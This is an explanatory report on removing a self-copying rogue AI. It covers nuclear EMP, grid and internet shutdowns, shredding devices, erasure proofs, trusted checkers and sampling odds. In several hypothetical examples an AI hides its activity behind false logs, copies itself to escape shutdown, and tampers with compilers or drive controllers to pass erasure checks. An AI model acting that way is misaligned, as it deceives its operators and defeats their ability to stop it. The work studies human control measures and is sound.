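Searching for devices one at a time is slow, and every search method misses some. If people could disable all the hardware in a large area at once, they wouldn't need an inventory of it. They could try to damage the hardware, cut off its electricity or cut its network connections. Of these, only damage can remove a stored copy of the AI, because a drive keeps its data without power or a network.

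The damage also has to reach the part that stores the data. If a voltage surge burns out a laptop's power circuit but leaves the storage chips intact, somebody could still move the drive to another computer and load the model from it.

Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He set aside microwave weapons and the bombing of power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to use on that scale. The remaining option for damaging hardware was a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes in or near space.

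### How an electromagnetic pulse works

The pulse has three parts. The first, E1, peaks within a few billionths of a second and is the main threat to electronics. E2 resembles the effect of nearby lightning. E3 can last for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, which can cause blackouts.

E1 damages electronics because any conductor, such as a wire or a metal track on a circuit board, acts as an antenna. The peak field is usually estimated at 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which could permanently damage small components. Longer wires pick up more, so a server attached to long cables is more exposed than a memory card in a drawer.

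A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre, while brick and concrete give less protection. Vermeer suspects that large data centres, the most likely targets, are among the better-shielded buildings.

The weapon generally has to explode less than 100 km up to produce a peak field on the ground. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Fields above 75% of the peak cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. A bigger bomb doesn't help much because the peak field levels off above a certain explosive yield.

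Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with fields that strong would take 50 to 100 detonations. At 100,000 square kilometres per detonation, the country's area of about 8 million square kilometres would take 80. For a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, he estimates about 150. At the same rate, all the world's land would take about 1,500. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the atmosphere and nobody knows how long the atmosphere takes to recover.

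### Damaged or briefly interrupted

Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse would be viable only if four assumptions held. One is that it would damage or disrupt enough electronics, which he thinks nobody can confirm without setting off a real pulse. The closest thing to a real test was in 1962, when an American nuclear explosion in space knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms 900 miles away in Hawaii, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

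The EMP Commission, which the US Congress established in 2001, exposed 37 cars and 18 trucks to a simulated pulse in a laboratory. Staff raised the field in steps until the vehicle malfunctioned or they reached the simulator's limit of about 50,000 volts per metre. The table shows the results for vehicles with their engines running.

| Worst effect | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
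| Minor fault, such as blinking dashboard lights | 25 | 10 |
| Engine stopped but could restart | 3 | 2 |
| Damage that needed a repair | 1 | 1 |

The pulse interrupted or disturbed 40 of the 55 vehicles (73%) without doing damage that needed repair, and it damaged two (about 4%). It had no effect on any vehicle that was switched off.

A larger share of vehicles might be damaged at full strength, since staff stopped testing each vehicle at its first fault. According to Futurescience's *EMP Effects on Vehicles*, very few vehicles were tested up to the simulator's maximum, and some Commission staff thought the Commission's published wording on vehicles was quite misleading. The newest vehicle tested was from 2003, so the results may not apply to modern cars.

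Computers seem to be more sensitive than cars. Earlier data on computer networks showed effects starting at 4,000 to 8,000 volts per metre and damage at 8,000 to 16,000. A pulse would therefore interrupt some computers but probably damage few in a metal-sided building that reduced the peak field to 5,000 volts per metre. Damage would be likely in a concrete building that reduced the field only threefold, to about 17,000.

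In a study of the American transmission grid between 2016 and 2019, the electricity research institute EPRI tested digital protective relays, small computers that disconnect power lines when they detect a fault. A moderately powerful E1 pulse could disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines, and a severe one about 15%, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. These percentages include relays that would only be disrupted, so permanent damage could be much rarer.

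The danger to the relays came mainly through the cables. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, reported that the relays withstood the field itself better than expected but failed at lower cable voltages than expected. The simulated cables picked up more voltage than predicted. A fully enclosed metal building gave the relays adequate protection.

EPRI's conclusions are disputed. Nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists met in 2019 at a summit that began a review of the study, according to *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). The resulting critique, the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), warned that governments relying on EPRI's methods would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI based its model on an explosion 200 km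 up, while Vermeer expects peak fields from explosions below 100 km. However, EPRI also considered a field of 50,000 volts per metre.

Even if the critics are right about the grid, a pulse is poorly suited to removing stored copies. The vehicle tests suggest that equipment is much safer when switched off, and a dormant copy is likely to be on equipment that is off. A spare drive also has no long cables to pick up a surge. A pulse strong enough to stop most running computers could therefore leave the copies that are hardest to find untouched.

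### Weapons, collateral damage and retaliation

Vermeer also assumes that enough suitable weapons would be available. The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, so it could in principle supply 150, but each would need a missile that could detonate it at the right place and height. A tenth of the world's land could include most large cities, but phones and drives elsewhere would get a weaker pulse or none.

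The attack must also harm the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight it. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover after people had crippled their own computers, communications and power supply. People would need those same computers and communications to find the copies that the pulse had missed.

Finally, other countries with nuclear weapons would have to refrain from retaliating. To them, the detonations would look like the start of a nuclear attack unless the United States had convinced them otherwise in advance. Convincing them would take time and cooperation, which would undermine the main attraction of a pulse, that one country could use it quickly and alone. In the 2025 RAND crisis exercise, Smith and colleagues found that participants favoured incompatible responses to a cyberattack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue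 AI. A foreign government that saw nuclear explosions overhead would have to make a similar judgement, probably in minutes.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. He adds that if people knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut the power to that data centre or region. A pulse is therefore most tempting when nobody knows where the AI is, but it would then have to cover the most land.

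### Cutting the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded that American officials couldn't quickly cut the power to a data centre within the law. It describes six increasingly drastic responses and puts grid disconnection last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
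|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Developer, company using the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
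| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The white paper focuses on a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable hardware. It suggests that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if an AI threatened civilisation. In its main example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the company false logs so that the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't switch the agent off because it controls neither the adapted model nor the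 servers.

If the companies refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Electricity law doesn't provide for disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency like this, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), and the AI might copy itself elsewhere while a court considered the request. Texas passed a law in 2025 that allows power cuts to data centres, The Spokesman-Review reported, but its purpose is to protect the grid when electricity is short. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

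Finding the right building could also be difficult. A company needs far less computing power to run a model than to train it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

Even when officials have identified the right building and have a court order, backup power may keep it running. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (alchristie, 2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that about 70 data centres in Virginia switched to backup supplies when a power line failed in July 2024, and about 40 did the same in February 2025. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave, to free electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The government can evidently get data centres to stop drawing power from the grid, but they are designed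 to keep computing without it.

Some future data centres won't use the grid. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas with no grid connection, and 30 miles away Microsoft is developing another of about 2 gigawatts, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). To stop such a site from outside, officials would have to cut its gas supply.

Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger everyone else's electricity supply. Power stations' output has to match demand closely, and in each Virginia incident demand suddenly fell by up to 2,000 megawatts. The grid operator reduced supply in time, but one of its senior managers worried about a drop of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Shutting down a region's data centres in stages would be safer for the grid, but it would give the AI more time to move.

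Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a power cut is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A cut could still help eradicate the AI if technicians used the time to enter the building, shut down the generators and remove the drives.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet, none of which would delete anything.

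Governments could interfere with routing, the system networks use to exchange information about where to send data. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller or private networks.

They could also shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. But computers can still communicate if they already have the numerical addresses. The shutdown would make the internet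 hard for people to use, but an AI could get around it by keeping its own list of addresses.

The third way is to disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would be impossible on any useful timescale because satellites, connections within countries and private links between companies would remain.

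Each method would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without the internet, which they would normally use to send instructions, compare inventories and distribute clean software.

Vermeer also considered a specialised AI that would spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue one. This is the only option he examined that could remove copies without damaging hardware, but he thinks it is speculative and warns that people might lose control of the new AI too. It would need the network to spread, so it would conflict with an internet shutdown, and it couldn't reach copies on disconnected drives.

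### Collecting and shredding devices

If no weapon can reliably destroy the devices where they are, governments could order people to hand them in. Recyclers already collect a lot of old electronics. The United Nations estimates that people threw away 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2022, and that 13.8 million tonnes of it (22.3%) went through documented recycling.

Suppose governments wanted to destroy 7 billion smartphones weighing 0.2 kg each and 2 billion computers averaging 4 kg. These are round numbers, chosen to show the scale:

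7 billion × 0.2 kg = 1.4 million tonnes

2 billion × 4 kg = 8 million tonnes

The total is 9.4 million tonnes. At the 2022 rate, the world's recyclers could process that in about eight months if they accepted nothing else. But most of what they handle is refrigerators, washing machines and other household equipment, often in plants that aren't designed to shred storage chips finely. Phones, desktop computers, routers and similar small equipment made up 4.6 million tonnes of that year's waste, and recyclers handled about 1 million tonnes of it. At that rate, the job would take more than nine years. The actual time would probably fall between these two estimates, since plants could work extra shifts and governments could build more shredders.

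Removing the drives from computers first would leave much less to shred. If a computer's drive weighs 0.1 kg on average, 2 billion drives weigh 200,000 tonnes. Phones have their storage soldered in, so workers would have to shred them whole, which brings the total to 1.6 million tonnes, or about 19 months at the slower rate. If removing a drive took ten minutes, removing 2 billion would take 333 million hours, a year's work for about 167,000 people. A large government programme could employ that many.

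Replacing the devices would take longer. Manufacturers sell about 1.2 billion smartphones and fewer than 300 million computers a year, so at current rates it would take almost six years to replace the phones and about seven for the computers. The factories also run on computers, some of which would be targeted too.

These figures leave out servers, cars, external drives and memory cards. They also assume that everyone cooperates, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. Shredders can destroy only the devices that people bring to them, so someone would still have to find the rest.

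### What people would lose

Estimates of the harm from an electromagnetic pulse differ widely. Pry (2014), in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Protection and Security Technologies*, told Congress that a pulse could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. EPRI's Randy Horton said his institute's research didn't show that, according to Utility Dive. EPRI expects a pulse could black out several states but not the whole country for years.

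Neither estimate fits Vermeer's scenario well. Pry's figure depends on a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, which EPRI considers unlikely. But EPRI modelled the effects of a single explosion on the transmission grid, and did not study power stations, water systems or telecommunications. Eighty explosions over one country would probably do far more damage, and repair crews would have few undamaged regions to get parts from.

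Ordinary blackouts are a better guide to how people die when the power fails. Researchers estimated that the blackout of August 2003, which lasted a day or two, caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to millions of homes in Texas. Officials counted 246 deaths, many from cold, and more than 10 million people were told to boil their water. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for months, and the government accepted an estimate of 2,975 deaths. The storms themselves caused some of the deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico, so those totals don't measure the effect of power loss alone.

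People who depend on ventilators, oxygen machines or dialysis at home are in danger within hours of losing power. Hospitals have generators, but those need fuel deliveries. Water companies need electricity to treat and pump water, and sewage can back up when the pumps stop. City shops typically stock only several days' food. The trucks that resupply them need fuel, but few filling stations have a generator to run their pumps.

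An internet shutdown would leave the power on, at least at first, but would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial systems. Destroying phones and computers would do similar harm for longer, because restoring the network wouldn't make the devices work again. Hospitals would lose patient records that weren't on paper, and many people would have no way to call an ambulance.

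Governments could reduce the harm by sparing the computers that hospitals, water companies and food distributors need. But those computers could also hold copies of the AI, so someone would have to inspect or clean each one.

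## Checking that the work is complete

Before restoring power and networks after an operation against a rogue AI, people would need to know whether workers had cleaned or destroyed every device on the list, and whether the list included every device that could hold a copy of the AI. Good records and technical tests can largely answer the first question, but the second is harder.

Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging, but thinks the response to an incident should still work if verification is poor. That is plausible for containment, since an AI without electricity can't act whether or not anyone can prove the power is off. It is less plausible for eradication, because people would rely on verification when deciding to turn the electricity back on.

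### Records of destroyed devices

Nobody can identify a shredded drive, so people have to collect the evidence beforehand. Organisations that retire computers usually keep a record of each one. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Information Technology Procedures* tell staff to record the type of device, the date, who removed it, where it came from and its serial number, if it has one. A contractor then destroys the device, sometimes in front of a witness, and issues a certificate of destruction. The owner can compare the serial numbers on the certificate with its own list.

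The American bank Morgan Stanley shows how this can fail. When its brokerage business closed two data centres in 2016, it used a moving company that had no experience of destroying data. The mover was supposed to have a specialist firm wipe the drives, but soon stopped using that firm and began selling the equipment to another company, which believed the drives were already blank. The mover sold about 4,900 devices, according to *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many couldn't store data, but the equipment included about 1,000 hard drives.

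The buyer issued documents confirming only that it had taken possession of the equipment. The mover emailed them to Morgan Stanley as "certificates of destruction", and the bank didn't review them. It discovered the problem in October 2017, when a consultant in Oklahoma told the bank that he had bought some of the drives online and could read its data. Most of the drives were still missing in 2022.

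Morgan Stanley found another failure by checking its own records. It retired about 500 small servers from its branches in 2019 and realised in February 2020 that four were missing. In 2021 it checked all its past branch equipment and found that another 38 were missing. The bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for its failures, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Even genuine certificates can be hard to match to a list. When Morgan Stanley retired 61 servers in 2017, the mover's certificate didn't identify the 244 hard drives inside them. The bank asked for a new certificate, but the serial numbers on it didn't match the bank's records. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so the bank had to settle the question with information from the manufacturers. In an operation against a rogue AI, workers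 should therefore match the serial numbers to the list before they shred the drives.

A hospital trust in Brighton, England, had about 1,000 old hard drives in a locked room, and its computer services provider hired a man to destroy them on site over five days in September and October 2010. He stole at least 252 of them from the hospital, according to *NHS Trust fined £325,000 following data breach* (2012), a statement by the UK Information Commissioner's Office. The trust couldn't explain how he got them out. Staff usually supervised him, and he probably didn't know the code to the room, but he would have left the building for breaks.

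He sold at least 232 of the drives on an auction site. His certificate should have listed the serial number of every drive, but he supplied one generic document for the whole batch, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says £325k fine "sets an example"*. After a data recovery company bought four of the drives, the ICO received an assurance that no others were affected. Four months later, a university reported that one of its students had bought more. The trust said it was confident that the man had destroyed most of the 1,000 drives, but it had no log to support this. The trust disputed the fine and said it had recovered every drive sold online. The ICO said all 232 were accounted for, but some had not been recovered.

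In both cases, the owners learned about the drives because a buyer looked at the contents and someone reported it. If a drive held a rogue AI, the owners might not find out. The buyer might not recognise a large file of numbers as a model, and could erase it, ignore it or try to run it.

Under a better procedure, a worker would record each drive on removing it and seal it in a numbered container, and a second person would check the number again at the shredder. That person would need to see the drive itself, since a server case can be empty. Morgan Stanley's rules for backup tapes required more than a certificate. Contractors had to destroy tapes within 24 hours, and the bank had to inspect a random sample of the remains. The rules were not followed for any of the 40,000 tapes that the mover handled. People under pressure to finish an emergency operation would be tempted to skip the same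 steps.

Witnesses can also be wrong about whether a damaged drive is unreadable. About six months after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, searchers found a hard disk from one of its experiments in a dry lake bed. The outside was burnt and cracked, but the data recovery company Kroll Ontrack cleaned the platters, put them in another drive and recovered about 99% of the data. Physicists published the results of the experiment in 2008. The company could recover nothing from two other drives on the shuttle, so severe damage often does make data unrecoverable. But a witness who judged by appearance would probably have declared all three drives destroyed.

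### Proving that a device is empty

A cleaned device still exists, so people can test it. The simplest test is to ask the device what it is storing, but malicious software could give a false answer. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, described a test that doesn't depend on the honesty of the software being tested. It uses the fact that a full memory has no room for anything else:

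1. The checker, a separate computer, generates enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory and sends it to the device.
2. The device stores the random data, which overwrites whatever was there before.
3. The device sends the data back, or sends a short checksum calculated from all of it.
4. The checker compares the answer with the correct one. If they match, it sends the device clean software.

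The data has to be random because a device could compress a predictable pattern and use the space it saved to keep the old contents. The device could also calculate an ordinary checksum as the data arrived, without storing the data, so Perito and Tsudik's checksum requires a key, which is the last part of the random data. The device can't start calculating until the key arrives, so it has to store the rest of the data until then.

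Filling 1 MB of memory at 250,000 bits a second takes 32 seconds (8,000,000 ÷ 250,000). Perito and Tsudik tested a wireless sensor with that nominal speed, but its radio reached only about a third of it. Sending 644 KB took about 59 seconds, and calculating the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

A 1 TB drive that can write 500 MB a second would take about 33 minutes to fill and roughly as long to read back for the checksum. The checker would need a direct connection to the drive, because sending the data over a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second would take 22 hours.

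The checker can save time by testing random blocks of memory instead of all of them. Perito and Tsudik consider a sensor with 5,120 blocks of memory, 51 of which hold malicious code. If the checker tests 512 blocks, their formula gives about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of the 51 (they print 99.94%, apparently a slip).

This shortcut works well for finding a model because models are large. The 3.9 GB version of Bonsai 27B would take up 0.39% of a 1 TB drive. If the drive still held the model in place of that much random data, testing 1,000 randomly chosen blocks would have a 98% chance of detecting this, and testing 2,000 would have a 99.96% chance. The drive would still have to receive all the random data first.

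#### Hidden memory and outside help

The proof works only if the checker knows how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker has changed only software and that the checker fills all the writable memory. Many solid-state drives have spare memory that the checker can't fill. The drive in NIST's example could pass the test with 124 GB of old data still inside. If the AI had altered the drive's controller, a technician would have to read the memory chips directly or destroy the drive. The test is therefore most convincing on simple microcontrollers, which can't hold a capable model.

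The device must also have no outside help. If it could forward the random data to another computer, that computer could calculate the answer while the device kept its old contents. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio during the test. A technician could also put the device in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but would have to do this for every device.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, by Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, replaces complete isolation of the device with a time limit on its replies. After filling the memory, the checker asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and measures how long each reply takes. A device that has to fetch the block from a distant helper will reply late. The method assumes that any helper is farther away than the device, so it wouldn't detect help from a computer in the same room or another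 chip in the same product.

These tests work on real hardware, at least on a small scale. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three microcontrollers with between 138 KB and 440 KB of memory. Slow devices needed several seconds, and no method was best in every setting. Some methods guarantee much less than full erasure, including one from 2014 that can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The newer methods guarantee 90% erasure in an example where a device with 8 KB of memory must answer 71 timed questions and a cheating device has at most a one in 1,000 chance of passing. The remaining 0.8 KB couldn't hold a model, but it might hold a very short program.

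#### Starting from a known state

Emptying a device's memory isn't enough if malicious code is still running elsewhere in the device, such as in the network card. In *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, Gligor and Woo (2019) set a stricter goal, that the device should contain exactly what the checker chose and start running from that state. Many existing methods rely on a secret key or a special security chip, but Gligor and Woo's method needs neither. Extra computing power outside the device gives an attacker no advantage, as long as the attacker can't use it to help the device during the test.

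The checker asks the device to do a calculation on its entire memory. The device combines each word of memory, v, with a random number, s, and uses the results as the coefficients of a polynomial:

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … (mod p)

Here ⊕ is an operation that mixes two numbers bit by bit, x is another random number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, p. The fastest way to calculate this is Horner's rule, which rewrites a + bx + cx² as a + x(b + cx), so that each word needs only one multiplication and one addition. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a real computer, no other program can match Horner's rule in both time and memory. To survive, malicious code would need extra time or space, and the checker would see a late or wrong answer.

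*TrustCheckpoints* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) describes the first working version, built on a small commercial computer board. It checks 192 KB of fast memory 500 times in about ten seconds. To survive, malicious code has to move into slower memory and back on every pass, and the delays add up until the checker detects them. The prototype reliably detected a single added instruction.

The method would be hard to use on a larger computer. At the same speed, 500 passes over 16 GB of memory would take more than nine days, though a faster processor would shorten this. The method also requires the memory being checked to be faster than any other storage, so it can't check an ordinary drive directly. Technicians could instead use it to establish a clean starting point, then run a trustworthy program from there to erase the drive.

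The timing must also be steady. Doku and Dinda found that a hot processor could slow down by tens of milliseconds, so the processor has to run at a fixed speed and other components have to be quiet. Gligor and Woo add that the checker must test every chip in the machine at the same time. Otherwise one chip could help another pass, or reinfect it after its test. A server with a dozen drives and several network cards would need a separate, carefully timed test for each device.

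The evidence is weaker still for AI accelerators. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the Nvidia H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use. They tested ways to infer its activity from outside by giving it demanding tasks and timing the answers. One test checks whether data is in the accelerator's own fast memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. This could help show that a model isn't running, but they offer their measurements as indicators rather than proof.

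| Test | Largest memory in the trials described | What people must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the memory (Perito and Tsudik) | 644 KB | known memory size, unaltered hardware, no outside help |
| Filling the memory, with timed questions (Bursuc and colleagues) | 440 KB, in later trials by Gil-Pons and colleagues | known memory size, any helper is farther away |
| Timed calculation (Doku and Dinda) | 192 KB in the fast test | honest checker, unaltered hardware, steady timing, accurate measurements from a clean device |

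### Can people trust the checker?

All these tests depend on the checker being trustworthy. If the AI had altered it, the checker could approve every device it tested.

Reading the checker's source code wouldn't prove that the checker can be trusted. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. Thompson described a compiler altered to do two extra things. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. When it translated a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to the copy.

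Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong, but the existing compiler would put the alterations back every time someone used it to compile a new version. He concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves. A rogue AI that had altered a widely used compiler might make newly compiled erasure programs skip its files, even though their source code was clean.

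The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack and described it in full in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose that people suspect compiler A but have its source code and an unrelated compiler, B. They use B to translate A's source code into a new version of A, then use that version to translate the same source code again. They compare the result with the original A. If A has not been tampered with and the process always gives the same output for the same input, the two will match exactly. If A contains Thompson's alterations and B doesn't, they will differ.

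Wheeler's test greatly weakens Thompson's conclusion, because B can have other flaws as long as it is free of the same attack. That is a reasonable assumption about human attackers, who would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. It is less safe if a very capable AI had access to both, so B should come from a machine that the AI couldn't have reached. The test also shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to read the code. It doesn't check the processor that runs the compiler.

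Checking would need to start with hardware that the AI never had a chance to alter. The best candidates are computers made before the AI existed and kept offline ever since. They should be simple enough for engineers to inspect, and their software should be on media that can't be rewritten. The device specifications should be on paper or in an archive of similar age, because a proof of erasure is unreliable if the stated memory size is wrong. The computer running the checks also needs a physical source of random numbers, so that an AI can't predict the tests.

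Such a checker needn't be expensive. Doku and Dinda did their timing with a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board that costs a few dollars, although a larger board generated the questions. According to Research Features, Gligor argues that a simple external checker is enough and that people can confirm it is trustworthy without relying on other unchecked components. Governments could make and store these checkers in advance, preferably in several designs from unrelated manufacturers, so that technicians could compare their results. If every team used the same design, a single hidden fault could affect the whole operation.

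### Was every device on the list?

None of these tests can find a device that nobody brought to the checker. Arms inspectors face the same problem when a country declares its weapons, since they can count everything declared and still not know what the country left out. Two well-documented cases turned out very differently.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them by the time it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material, and in 1993 it publicly admitted making the weapons. The IAEA's inspectors could weigh and analyse the uranium in the inventory. To judge whether any was missing, they used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced.

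At first the figures didn't agree. After much more work, the inspectors concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount. They also interviewed former staff and visited the weapons programme's former sites, and South Africa let them go to sites it hadn't declared. In 1993 the IAEA reported finding no sign that the inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme remained. It had acknowledged how hard it is to prove completeness in a country that has run a large nuclear programme for many years.

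Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised their removal, and by January 2016 contractors had destroyed all the declared chemicals. But from 2014 onwards OPCW experts found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

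After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond those declared might have been connected to chemical weapons. In a decade of inspections, inspectors had found that the declaration was incomplete but had not determined what was missing.

The main differences were that South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it and had kept the plant's logs. A company that had lost control of an AI would probably be as cooperative as South Africa, but an AI trying to survive would behave more like Syria's government, and some owners of infected devices might too.

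The uranium calculation also depended on a physical limit that doesn't apply to software. The uranium and work put into a plant limit how much enriched uranium it can produce, so its records set a maximum for how much could be missing. Copying a file uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged, so someone could make a thousand copies without anything going missing. The nearest substitute would be network companies' records of large data transfers. Moving the 1.4 TB version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, might be noticeable in a small company's traffic. But the records wouldn't show a copy that someone carried out on a drive, and many network operators don't keep them for long.

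Chips are physical objects, so manufacturers can count how many they make. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats undeclared computing clusters as a separate problem from checking what declared chips are doing. Declared chips could sign certificates describing their work, but these would reveal nothing about an undeclared cluster. Tamper-resistant chips that block forbidden work could fill this gap wherever they were, but they face major technical obstacles. They also would not prevent copies of the AI from being kept on ordinary drives.

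### What a random sample can find

If checking every device took too long, people might inspect a random sample, which is a good way to measure how often something goes wrong. Suppose workers have cleaned a million devices, and inspectors pick 3,000 at random and find no surviving copy of the AI. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one device in 1,000 still holds a copy. This would be strong evidence that the work was done well, but nearly 1,000 devices could still hold copies.

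To be likely to find a single surviving copy of the AI, inspectors must check most of the devices. If they check 90% at random with a perfect test, they have a 90% chance of finding it. To have a 99% chance, they must check 99%. If the test misses one copy in 20, checking 90% of the devices gives only an 85.5% chance (0.9 × 0.95).

Sampling works better inside a drive than across a population of devices, because a model has to occupy many blocks of a drive and finding any one of them exposes the copy. A sample can easily miss a single surviving device among a million. If several devices survived, inspectors would be more likely to find at least one. They should then check every other device, since finding one does little to help locate the rest.

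The 90% figure also assumes that the surviving device is on the list. To find unlisted devices, inspectors would have to search rooms rather than work from the list. Searching a random sample of rooms would be enough for the two-list estimate, but finding every device would require searching every room.

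## The chance and the consequences of missing one device

An operation against a rogue AI could clean or destroy almost every device that held a copy and still leave usable copies on a few. The case for hunting down every copy assumes that a single remaining one could bring the AI back. The strength of that case depends on how likely an operation is to leave copies behind and on what they could do afterwards.

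### The chance of leaving none

Suppose that M devices hold a copy of the AI, and that the operation has the same small chance, q, of missing each one, whatever happens to the others. On average it will leave M × q survivors. The chance of leaving none is the chance of catching the first device, times the chance of catching the next, and so on for all M:

(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−Mq)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If M × q equals 1, the operation leaves one surviving device on average and has a 37% chance of leaving none.

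Suppose that the AI has copied itself to 200 million devices and workers miss only one in a million. That is far more careful than the hospital trust in Brighton, which lost about a quarter of its old drives from a single locked room. On average, 200 devices would still survive, and the chance that none did would be e^(−200), which is effectively zero. For a 95% chance that none survive, the average number of survivors has to be about 0.051 or less, which for 200 million devices means a miss rate of at most about 2.6 in 10 billion.

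| Devices holding a copy | Chance of no survivors if workers miss one in a million | Miss rate needed for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 195,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 in 19.5 million |
| 200 million | effectively zero | 1 in 3.9 billion |

The table strongly supports acting early. An organisation with good records might catch all of 100 copies, but no known procedure has a miss rate near one in 3.9 billion. In a real emergency, people wouldn't know which row applied, because M counts only the devices that hold a copy.

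### Misses that go together

Repeated searches could easily reach such low miss rates if each search were independent of the others. If each search missed one device in 1,000, four searches together would miss one in a trillion, and the expected number of survivors among 200 million devices would fall to 0.0002.

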